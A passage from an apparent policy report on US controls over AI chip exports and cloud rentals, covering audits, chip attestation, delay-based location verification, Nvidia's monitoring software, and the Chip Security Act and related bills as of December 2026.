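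Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and would limit them to customers above a certain size in high-risk countries. The obvious way to evade an audit is to rent from several cloud companies, each of which sees only part of the work. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share warning signs with one another, as banks do with fraud. A dishonest cloud company could also falsify its logs, so an auditor would have to compare them with something outside the company's control, such as the electricity bill. The 1,000 chips in the example would fill 125 servers and draw around 1.75 megawatts at full load, which would be difficult to hide from the power company.

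Lowering the threshold is another way to catch customers who divide up their work, but it affects many more people. Members of a working group that advised Tang and Tran thought that if someone could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. A tenth of the November threshold is about 33 B200s, or four servers, which a university department or a small start-up could easily rent. To connect the pieces of a divided job, cloud companies would also have to compare payment details, login times and patterns of use across accounts, most of which belong to lawful users. Some members of the group replied that a well-chosen threshold would still exclude most researchers, whose work uses far less computing than the largest training runs. That may be true of a threshold set for runs on the scale of the leading models, but it is harder to argue for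 a threshold of four servers.

### Chips inside China and inside the United States

BIS licences also restrict who may remotely use some of the chips allowed into China. Under the January 2026 policy for chips such as the H200, the buyer has to disclose its prospective remote users and block unauthorised ones. According to Morrison Foerster, the restrictions cover remote users that are located in or have an ultimate parent based in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. They also cover organisations under separate US restrictions, such as those on the Entity List.

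Because China is among these places, a Chinese cloud company that receives H200s under a licence cannot rent them to just any local firm. But BIS would find it hard to catch a company that did, since it will seldom have an inspector on site. Tang and Tran doubt that the United States can audit such conditions once both the chips and their users are in China. If BIS does learn of a violation, the licence gives it clear grounds to punish the company, for instance by refusing further exports.

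A data centre in a friendlier country should be easier to supervise. The operators that BIS approves in advance ("Data Center Validated End Users") already keep inventory logs, which help show that the machines are still there. If BIS added provisioning audits, it would also learn who was using the machines, and it could withdraw approval from an operator that refused to take part. Imposing an audit on these operators is easier than imposing one on a company that has already received everything it ordered.

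Washington can supervise a Chinese company's rental of chips in Malaysia more easily than the same rental in Virginia. If the company rents 1,000 B200s in Virginia, no hardware leaves the United States, so the November rule, which is about exports to data centres abroad, appears not to apply. Members of Tang and Tran's working group thought that attaching conditions to exports for overseas data centres was "quite doable", but they saw foreign use of American-based hardware as a more complicated problem.

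The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS could then require licences for remote access itself and penalise companies that provide it without a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the power would apply where foreign use poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would not have to treat a rental as an export of chips, which could make the November rule easier to defend.

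The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version the previous month (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the aim but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in mid-November ABC News still described it only as having passed the House. Unless the Senate acts before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation.

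### Whether a rental is safer than a sale

The case for allowing rentals is that the customer never holds the hardware. A cloud company can measure what a customer uses and cut off access within minutes, while a server in Shenzhen may run for years without the US government knowing. Tang and Tran note that owning chips can be cheaper and more predictable than renting them, and leaves a company less exposed to policy changes. A Chinese company that has to rent is therefore at some disadvantage even if nobody interrupts its service.

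The case against allowing rentals is that the customer still gets the computing power. BIS fears that this access could help China train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and other military uses. A customer that is cut off keeps any model it has already trained and copied to its own machines. Revoking access is more useful against a company that depends on rented chips to serve its users, because its service slows down or stops when it loses them. The ability to revoke a rental is therefore a good reason to tolerate some everyday use, but not a large training run, unless somebody notices the run before it ends.

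Revocation also depends on who controls the machines. The US government has strong leverage over an American cloud company, but it cannot switch off servers that belong to a company in Singapore. Putting that company on the Entity List restricts its future supplies but does not end the rentals it already provides. Listing can also take a long time. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had acted late, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

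A ban on all rentals to Chinese companies would also have drawbacks. Some customers would turn to cloud companies beyond the reach of US law, or to Chinese chips. Others might try to buy smuggled servers, which would be worse for the United States than rentals it could measure and end. Tang and Tran consider such substitution plausible in both directions, since easier access to H200s in China could reduce demand for rented chips. Nobody knows yet how large these effects will be, because the November rule has been in force for only a few weeks.

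The working group discussed, as one alternative, a "tiered" system with strict checks and location limits for the newest chips and easier access to older ones. The November rule has some of this flexibility, since it leaves small rentals unrestricted and lets BIS decide on larger ones case by case. For example, BIS could approve a rental by an American cloud company that reports on its customers and refuse the same rental by a new neocloud with one Chinese tenant. The server maker would help by finding out which of the two it is supplying before shipping the machines.

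## Oversight built into chips, servers and racks

Customer checks and cloud logs depend on the honesty of whoever keeps the records. Hardware can provide evidence that is harder to fake, because a device can hold a secret that its owner cannot read. Whether a server maker could build such a system alone depends on which part of the machine holds the secret and which company controls the software around it.

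### Where each function sits

The secret is a private key, a long number that a device uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The company that makes the device uses one signing key of its own to certify the device's key at the factory and another to sign firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware. A well-designed device rejects firmware without that signature, so the holder of the firmware key decides what the device can do.

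| Level | Typical functions | Who holds the keys | Who can update it | Could a server maker add it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Identity, firmware checks, performance counters | Chip designer | Chip designer signs updates; the owner installs them | No |
| Server | Management controller, start-up firmware, security module, case-opening sensor | Usually the server maker, but the module's manufacturer certifies the module | Server maker and its suppliers; the owner installs updates | Yes, for the server but not for the chip's identity |
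| Rack and network | Switches, power meters, door sensors, traffic records | Maker of each device, or the data-centre operator | The same companies | Partly; Nvidia controls the fastest links between its chips |

Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at the factory and starts only with signed firmware, as Ansari explains. It also has counters for operations, memory use and power. If a server maker wanted those counters to report to a regulator, or the chip to stop working without a licence, Nvidia would have to write and sign the firmware. Server makers often distribute Nvidia's updates with their own, but they cannot alter Nvidia's.

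Server makers have much more control over the rest of the server. Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that runs whenever the machine is plugged in. Administrators use it to read temperatures, restart the server and install firmware remotely. Server makers usually supply the controller's firmware, although large cloud companies often specify their own. Many servers also have a security module, which stores a private key and records what software the machine loaded at startup. A switch under the lid can log each time someone opens the case.

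A server maker could build a simple monitor from these parts without asking Nvidia. At the factory, it could sign a list of the components in each machine, including the AI chips' serial numbers, and the management controller could later report any changes. Some server makers already offer such lists so customers can detect parts swapped during shipping.

The weakness is that the monitor identifies the server rather than its chips, so a smuggler could remove the baseboard with its eight chips and leave the rest of the machine in place. The management controller should detect the missing board, but without a signature from the chip itself it has to rely on a serial number that a substitute could copy. The case-opening sensor cannot distinguish theft from repair, so an opening only justifies asking for fresh proof of which chips are inside. None of this would have helped with Alan Hao Hsu's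 purchases from Lenovo, because he bought baseboards without servers.

System integrators can act to some extent at the rack and network level. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes gathering evidence from a cluster's inputs and outputs, which a verifier could compare with the operator's account of what the machines did. The method does not address undeclared machines, so it would be more useful for supervising a known data centre than for catching smugglers.

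An integrator could also restrict the network. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections between them but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but could not efficiently join a larger training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring, presumably to prevent anyone from secretly adding a faster cable. Ansari is more doubtful that network limits would stay useful for long, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

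### Proving that a chip is genuine

Attestation is a device's cryptographic proof of its identity or the state of its software. Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service that Nvidia will require foreign neoclouds to use, relies on it. According to Nvidia, the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects measurements of the AI chip's firmware and settings, which the chip signs with a key that Nvidia has certified. The agent then sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware. The checks run daily or on demand, and the customer sees a pass or a fail.

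The replica servers in the Super Micro case could not have passed an attestation check, because a server without a working chip has no key to sign with. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors screen servers by serial number first, then confirm the result by attestation from a chip that is switched on. This would take longer than reading labels, but moving a label with a hair dryer would no longer be enough to pass an inspection.

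A pass does not show where the chip is or who is using it. A pass also depends on Nvidia, even when another company runs the check. Intel, which has its own attestation service, says in its documentation that a local verifier can replace Nvidia's online check but still needs Nvidia's reference values and certificate status. A server maker could build a similar service into its management software, but Nvidia would still decide what counts as a pass.

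### Measuring where a chip is

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, the signals can be spoofed and often cannot get through data centre walls. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place.

A check has four steps:

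1. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and because the chip signs it, another computer cannot answer in its place. The calculation is

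*maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a seller fears that a server meant to be in Singapore has gone to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A signal from Singapore would need at least 26 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return. If a landmark in Singapore gets a genuine reply from the server's chip in less time than that, the chip is not in Shenzhen.

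A reply in 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 kilometres. This rules out every part of China, but it does not prove that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur is also within that distance. The measured time includes the time the chip took to sign the number, which can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network or an indirect cable route could also cause the delay. A reply in 40 milliseconds, for example, allows a distance of up to 4,000 kilometres, which is enough to include Shenzhen. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned outline of how to build such a system, suggests that each landmark take about 20 measurements and use the fastest. The system would flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of slow replies over hours or days. Even then, the owner has only failed to show that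 the chip is in the right place, so the next step should be a visit rather than a penalty.

Combining several landmarks gives a better estimate. Measuring the delays between landmarks, whose locations are known, shows how delay relates to distance on real networks. The outline recommends a curve that covers about 95% of these observations. This gives a more precise distance estimate than the physical limit does, but it will sometimes be wrong. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, in which each landmark uses past data to assign a probability to every possible location, and the system picks the location that best fits all the landmarks' probabilities.

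Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *BFT-PoLoc*, located internet addresses to within 100 kilometres across much of the area they tested. Their method is designed to work even when some landmarks supply false data. According to the outline, they used 450 landmarks in the United States, and another team achieved similar precision in Europe with 80. Neither result shows how accurate the system would be in Southeast Asia, where most of the alleged smuggling routes run.

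Precision matters most near borders. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so even a landmark on the nearest stretch of Taiwan's coast would need a chip's reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out mainland China. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne that started much of this discussion, distinguished finding a chip anywhere in the world from the easier problem of showing that it is not in a restricted country. The paper said that the general problem still needed research but that the narrower check was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

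The server's role is small but necessary. Most AI chips cannot run the network exchange themselves, so the server's central processor passes the messages back and forth. The system has to prevent that processor from copying the chip's key, or the key could be used somewhere else. Newer designs that put the central processor next to the AI chips, such as Nvidia's GB200, make it harder to separate the two. The owner also has to let the messages through its firewall.

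No version of the check can locate a chip that is in a crate or switched off. Owners can also manipulate the measurements, and someone who gains control of a landmark can falsify its results. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing landmarks close together near high-risk countries and keeping a registry of where each chip should be. The verifier needs the registry to know which chips should reply, because a smuggled chip usually won't.

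### Cost and the state of Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the firmware at under $1 million and the cost of the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They cite the IAPS paper, but its summary puts the cost of setting up and maintaining a system for several years at less than $1 million. The estimates may differ because they are based on different numbers of landmarks. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 25 AI servers at $500,000 each.

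Investigating failed checks could easily cost more than the landmarks. If the system checked a million chips a day and network trouble caused one check in a thousand to fail, it would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. Repeating the checks would remove many of them, but not those caused by a lasting problem with a data centre's connection.

Researchers have built a rudimentary tool for estimating the location of an H100. Nvidia has been developing its own since at least December 2025, when it announced optional fleet-monitoring software. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the software would estimate a chip's location partly from how long communication with Nvidia's servers took. Nvidia planned to offer this first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than earlier generations.

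Fleet Intelligence is now generally available and free. It can monitor Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This is a serious gap because H100s and H200s account for much of the hardware in the smuggling cases.

It is also unclear how strong the software's evidence of location is. Nvidia's technical description explains attestation in detail, but on location it mentions only that customers can view their machines by zones, which are groups enrolled at the same site. It does not describe a timed and signed challenge. Yet Nvidia's November announcement presents the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. An auditor can rely much more on a measured limit on where a machine could be than on a location based mainly on what the customer entered at enrollment.

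In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the location-tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. The basic method is clearly feasible, since there is a prototype on the H100 and Nvidia is developing its own version, but it is still uncertain how well it would hold up against a determined smuggler.

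### What would need new hardware

Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives examples from each level and adds the companies that would probably have to build them.

| Readiness | Examples | Who would probably build it |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection | Cloud companies, data-centre operators, inspectors |
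| Near-term: engineering work but no fundamental research | Software location checks, chip registries, attestation using existing commercial features, external limits on cluster size | Mainly chip designers, with sales records from server makers and network limits from integrators |
| Requires research and development | Tamper-resistant location hardware, counters that measure training, off-switches, attestation that could withstand a state | Mainly chip designers |
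| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically, network limits built into chips | Chip designers and governments |

None of the 20 mechanisms is specific to a server maker's own components, such as the management controller. Ansari was writing about what governments would need to know or control. That is mostly what the chip is doing, which the server maker's components can observe only from outside.

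A counter that measures training is an example of why the third level would take so long. One design puts thousands of small security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, so space is not the main obstacle. But Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years. Nvidia could adapt the H100's existing counters sooner, but those were designed for finding faults, and firmware can access them too easily to keep them secure against the chip's owner.

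An add-on processor might give server makers a larger role in oversight. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a second processor beside an existing AI chip could report the chip's location. They also discuss a more ambitious design, FlexHEG, in which a secure processor supervises the AI chip and an enclosure protects both from tampering. They think one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips.

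A server maker has the factories and technicians to do this. It could also hold the new processor's keys, or let an independent auditor hold them. But the enclosure matters, because a processor that reports its own location is useful only if nobody can separate it from the AI chip. To supervise the chip's work, the processor would also need access to the chip's connections, and the server maker would probably need Nvidia's help to provide that access.

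### Security, privacy and trust

One objection is that any feature for checking chips gives attackers something new to exploit. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, replies that these checks would extend existing attestation through a software update and so add no new hardware weaknesses. New software and network connections can still have weaknesses, though. Nvidia limits the risk by making its agent read-only and publishing the source code. The risk would be greater if a server maker put the check in the management controller, because the controller can restart the machine and replace its firmware. Careful operators therefore keep management controllers off the public internet.

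Scher and Thiergart consider extraction of a chip's private key the main security problem, because whoever had the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead of a stored key. They recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

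Ansari argues that the protection does not have to be perfect. A laboratory with state backing might defeat the security on individual chips, but doing so for thousands would be very expensive. To deter commercial smugglers, the protection only needs to make cheating cost more than it earns. Against governments, it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence an inspector can find. This seems a reasonable standard for export control, where a smuggler has to move a lot of hardware to make much difference.

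The privacy objection is stronger against Nvidia's software than against location checks in general. Fleet Intelligence collects data on power, temperature, errors and how busy each chip is, which could reveal a good deal about a cloud company's business. Nvidia supplies these companies and also rents capacity from some AI clouds. Customers can inspect the software agent's code and output, but this does not control what Nvidia does with the data afterwards. A location check needs only a signed reply and a time. IAPS describes it as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are, without giving anyone a general power to monitor them. A regulator could require location checks without requiring the other data.

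Foreign buyers may also fear that a company able to locate their chips could turn them off. Chinese officials have warned about tracking and backdoors in US chips, according to Vietnam Star, a news site that carried Nvidia's response that "there is no kill switch." A location check does not require a kill switch, but some researchers would eventually like to combine the two. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or limit a chip whose location nobody can verify, and the unsigned outline suggests slowing down chips that fail the check, but only after the system has proved reliable. Buyers therefore have some reason to worry about future updates. Publishing the agent can ease their concerns about that software, but not about the firmware, which only Nvidia can sign.

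Governments have the opposite problem. They must trust Nvidia to report on its own customers. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers both write the firmware and run the landmarks. It would be better for BIS or an accredited auditor to run at least some of the landmarks, because Nvidia would then find it harder to overlook bad news about a large buyer. The auditor would still depend on Nvidia to certify the chips' keys.

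### Designers or installers

Server makers can design oversight into the server, but their role with the AI chip is mainly to install it. They cannot create the chip's identity, change its firmware or decide whether it passes attestation. Nvidia can do all three and also give its software directly to the customer, as it does with Fleet Intelligence.

Installing the agent still has some value. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois system integrator with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for chips. A server maker could go further by installing the agent before shipment, testing it when the machines start up at the customer's site and making continued reports a condition of the sale.

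A server maker's sales records may be its most valuable contribution, because a verifier could use them to work out which chips should have reported but have not.

For instance, the seller could require every machine to complete a location check within 60 days of delivery. Servers that had gone to China or were still in a warehouse would miss the deadline. Some honest customers would also miss it because their building or power supply was late, so the seller could send someone to inspect the site before shipping the next order. In the Super Micro case, a deadline like this could have revealed a problem months before the August 2025 audit.

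The server maker could set the deadline itself, but the location check would depend on the chip's key and firmware. A law that required Dell or Super Micro to sell only servers with secure location checks would therefore also have to require Nvidia and AMD to provide those checks.

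## What chip and server companies have lobbied for

Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act since May 2025. The Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks, or one of a few substitutes, for advanced AI chips that go abroad. By early December 2026 it was close to becoming part of the annual defence bill. Nvidia and its trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), have argued publicly about export rules. It is much harder to establish what Super Micro, Dell, HPE and Lenovo wanted.

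Federal lobbying reports show only part of what chip and server companies have lobbied for. Every quarter, companies that lobby Congress report their total lobbying spending and the issues and bills they worked on. They do not have to state which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. If a report from Dell listed the Chip Security Act, Dell might have supported the bill, opposed it or asked for a change to one definition.

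### Nvidia's changing position

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, gave the best-known figure for Nvidia's lobbying at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026. He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied in 2025, with White House support, to remove the measure from that year's defence bill. The final defence bill did not include it.

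The $5 million figure comes from an accusation and may include work on other issues. Even if it is accurate, Nvidia took in that much about every 12 minutes in the year to January 2026, so the sum is weak evidence of how much the outcome mattered to the company.

Nvidia also tried to persuade the public that smuggling was not a serious problem. In May 2025 Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and will not fit in a backpack. Nvidia was lobbying against export restrictions at the time, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. His point about weight applies to whole racks, but most of the known cases involve ordinary servers, or boards that a courier can carry. BIS agents had intercepted part of Alan Hao Hsu's order in Atlanta three months before Huang's remarks, although prosecutors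 had not yet announced the case.

By the December 2026 hearing, Huang had changed his account. He told the committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony, gives Nvidia's general position but names no bill. Huang wrote that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that American buyers should get the most advanced chips first. He also wrote that no company can stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government.

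In denying wrongdoing, Huang wrote that he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed" was diverting them or would do so. The knowledge standard in the export rules is broader than belief. The denial also does not cover sales by server makers that had bought their chips from Nvidia.

### The first version of the Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its main sponsor is Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every covered product before its export, re-export or in-country transfer. It covered both individual chips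 and computers under category 4A090, which include servers.

Anyone licensed or otherwise authorised to export these products would also have had to tell BIS promptly about credible information that one was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce could have kept a record of each product's location and current user, and required those exporters, including server makers, to supply the details.

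The bill would also have required Commerce to study, within a year, whether to mandate further measures, including ways to check what a chip is computing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Modifying such a chip could mean slowing it down or switching it off.

### What the committee passed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a different version on 26 March 2026. Huizenga's press release, *UNANIMOUS*, reports a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main passages of the committee's text and compares its deadlines with those in the original version.

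| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably show whether a product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Ways to comply | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | About four options, including on-site audits, signed company statements and location signals |
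| Reason to report to BIS | Credible information about diversion or tampering | The mechanism fails to rule out diversion, or there is evidence of tampering |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years |
| Requiring those mechanisms | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may |

Under the March version, Commerce has to require only one of the options and decides which. It could therefore satisfy the law with periodic audits, without requiring chips to report their location. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that operators who know an inspection is coming can prepare for it. The Super Micro case supports this objection, since Company-1 allegedly had time to fill three warehouses with replicas before a scheduled audit.

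Under the bill's longer deadlines, the basic requirement might not apply until December 2027 if the bill became law in December 2026, and Commerce could take until late 2030 to require anything stronger. The basic requirement would not cover machines already abroad unless someone re-exported or transferred them.

One of the changes made the bill stricter. Under the first version, a company that received no signal from its servers in Malaysia would not have had to report it. The second version could require a report once the company had had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

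Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the SIA, lengthened the deadlines. But the text was already changing in July 2025, when a redraft on the House Rules Committee's website listed on-site audits as an acceptable mechanism. An amendment dated 29 August, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the first deadlines to one year. The SIA's best-known criticism came seven months later, though chip companies could have made the same points privately much earlier.

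In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited "industry feedback" and technical help from the Trump administration, but did not name the companies that gave the feedback or say what they had asked for.

### Whom the bill would bind

The bill requires Commerce to make sure that a product has a security mechanism when it crosses a border or changes hands abroad, whichever company sells it. If Dell exports a server full of B200s, the requirement covers Dell's server. Lawmakers and reporters usually describe the bill more narrowly, as a duty on chip makers. Huizenga's release says that "advanced chip manufacturers" must add the security measures, and Reuters gave Nvidia as the example.

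The option Commerce chose would determine which company does the work. The chip designer would be mainly responsible for location signals, while an audit would rely on the server maker's serial numbers and sales contract. A signed statement could come from the server maker, the customer or both. The March text seems to let Commerce decide who has to report a failed check.

The bill has a gap that matters for server makers because its basic requirement covers only products that go abroad. Lenovo could still have sold Hsu's boards in Texas without any mechanism on them, and Hsu would then have broken an additional rule by exporting them. If Nvidia had built the check into the firmware of all its chips, the boards would still have carried it. If Commerce had chosen audits instead, no inspector would have had a reason to visit.

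The original reporting duty was similarly limited. A server maker that sold to a Japanese distributor without needing a licence would probably not have counted as holding an "authorization", so it might not have had to report rumours that the machines were in Shenzhen.

### The dispute over feasibility

The SIA warned in March 2026 that the bill's tracking mandates were "potentially infeasible." That is hard to reconcile with the account of Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, who said that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." MIT Technology Review published his account on 12 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

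Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, but Nvidia had already said something similar in public. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". This is a weaker statement than Foster's, because a company may be able to develop a feature without being ready within a year to install it on every chip it exports.

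The same advocacy group describes a letter in which technology and semiconductor trade associations asked for proof that the method works "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The group calls this a catch-22, since nobody can prove that a system works worldwide before deploying it there. A phased introduction would be a reasonable answer to both sides. Commerce could start with new chips in a few high-risk countries and measure how many honest customers fail the check.

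By March 2026, "infeasible" was also a poor description of the bill as a whole, because inspectors can already visit data centres and companies can already sign statements. The SIA's objection applied mainly to the toughest option, the location signal, which Commerce might never choose. The association's other criticism, "untested", was more accurate, because Nvidia's own tool was not yet in wide use.

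Nvidia may not have agreed with everything in the SIA's letter, since an association may object to a rule that one of its members could follow easily. Foster said he did not ask Nvidia's representatives why the company was not adopting such measures voluntarily, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds about two weeks later.

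Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced AI processors. A chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. Companies that dislike the current bill may come to see it as the milder of the two.

### Testing the industry's case

Cost is the easiest objection to test. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for running the landmark servers is $12.5 million a year, less than 0.01% of Nvidia's annual revenue. But a site visit for an audit can take a large share of the profit on a small order, so a small reseller has a stronger cost objection than Nvidia does, at least if Commerce requires a visit for every sale.

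Companies also fear losing sales to foreign rivals. Huang's principle about American technology reflects this concern, which the bill's sponsors share. The bill's original text suggests that reliable security mechanisms could allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries. If BIS relaxed licensing in return, a location check could help exporters win business.

A rival server maker in Taiwan would gain little from the bill, because the requirement would also apply when a foreign company re-exports Nvidia chips. Other chips, such as those made in China, would be more serious competition. So far there is little sign that stricter checks have driven buyers away from Nvidia, whose revenue doubled in a year. But demand for AI chips has been so strong that the company could have lost some customers without anyone noticing. The obligation to use Fleet Intelligence is also only days old.

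The Decoder cites a Reuters report in which software experts said that Nvidia could verify locations without compromising the security of its products. The original bill told Commerce to examine whether later mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities, but it should have required the same study for the first location check.

The concern about customer trust is better supported. Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives in the summer of 2025 over location tracking and other alleged risks in its H20 chips, when the US was still only discussing what changes it might want, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Distrust in China is a weak reason not to track B200s, which are not supposed to go there. Distrust matters more if buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf react the same way, and the passage on modifying stolen chips would have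 given them a reason to. A law that allowed location checks but ruled out remote shutdown would address much of this concern.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the defence bill

Supporters want to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Negotiators then had to agree on one text. Huizenga's proposal had changed little over the summer, and a June version published by the House Rules Committee (2026) kept the one-year deadline.

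The negotiators were considering three chip bills:

- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad.
- The AI Overwatch Act would limit legal sales to China and other countries of concern.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making equipment from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

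The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks has championed, has three main parts, according to Faisal. It would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to those countries for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. Senator McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, backed the language on remote use.

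BIS already presumes it will deny licenses to export the B200 to China, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop this administration or the next from relaxing the policy during those 18 months. The 30-day window could matter more for the H200, which BIS considers case by case. Neither part would do much about smuggling, which is already illegal.

Banks's question to Huang at the hearing ended with "and now you're saying you're for it?", which suggests that Huang had expressed support for the current measure. Supporting it would cost Nvidia little revenue. The company was not counting on revenue from China and has stopped its licensed sales of H200s there. Faisal puts its latest quarterly revenue from less advanced chips in China at $2.4 billion, or about 2% of the total. In 2025 Nvidia had more reason to hope that the market would reopen.

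Some opponents objected to using the defence bill at all. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) argued that Congress could protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry if it left such additions out of the bill.

That argument seems to have failed. On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include all three bills. He had not previously signalled support for them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with US permission, instead of being banned outright.

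As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text. Both chambers would still have to pass it and the president sign it. Until the text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure whether it keeps the March deadlines and options, or who would have to report a missing server.

### Do server makers speak for themselves?

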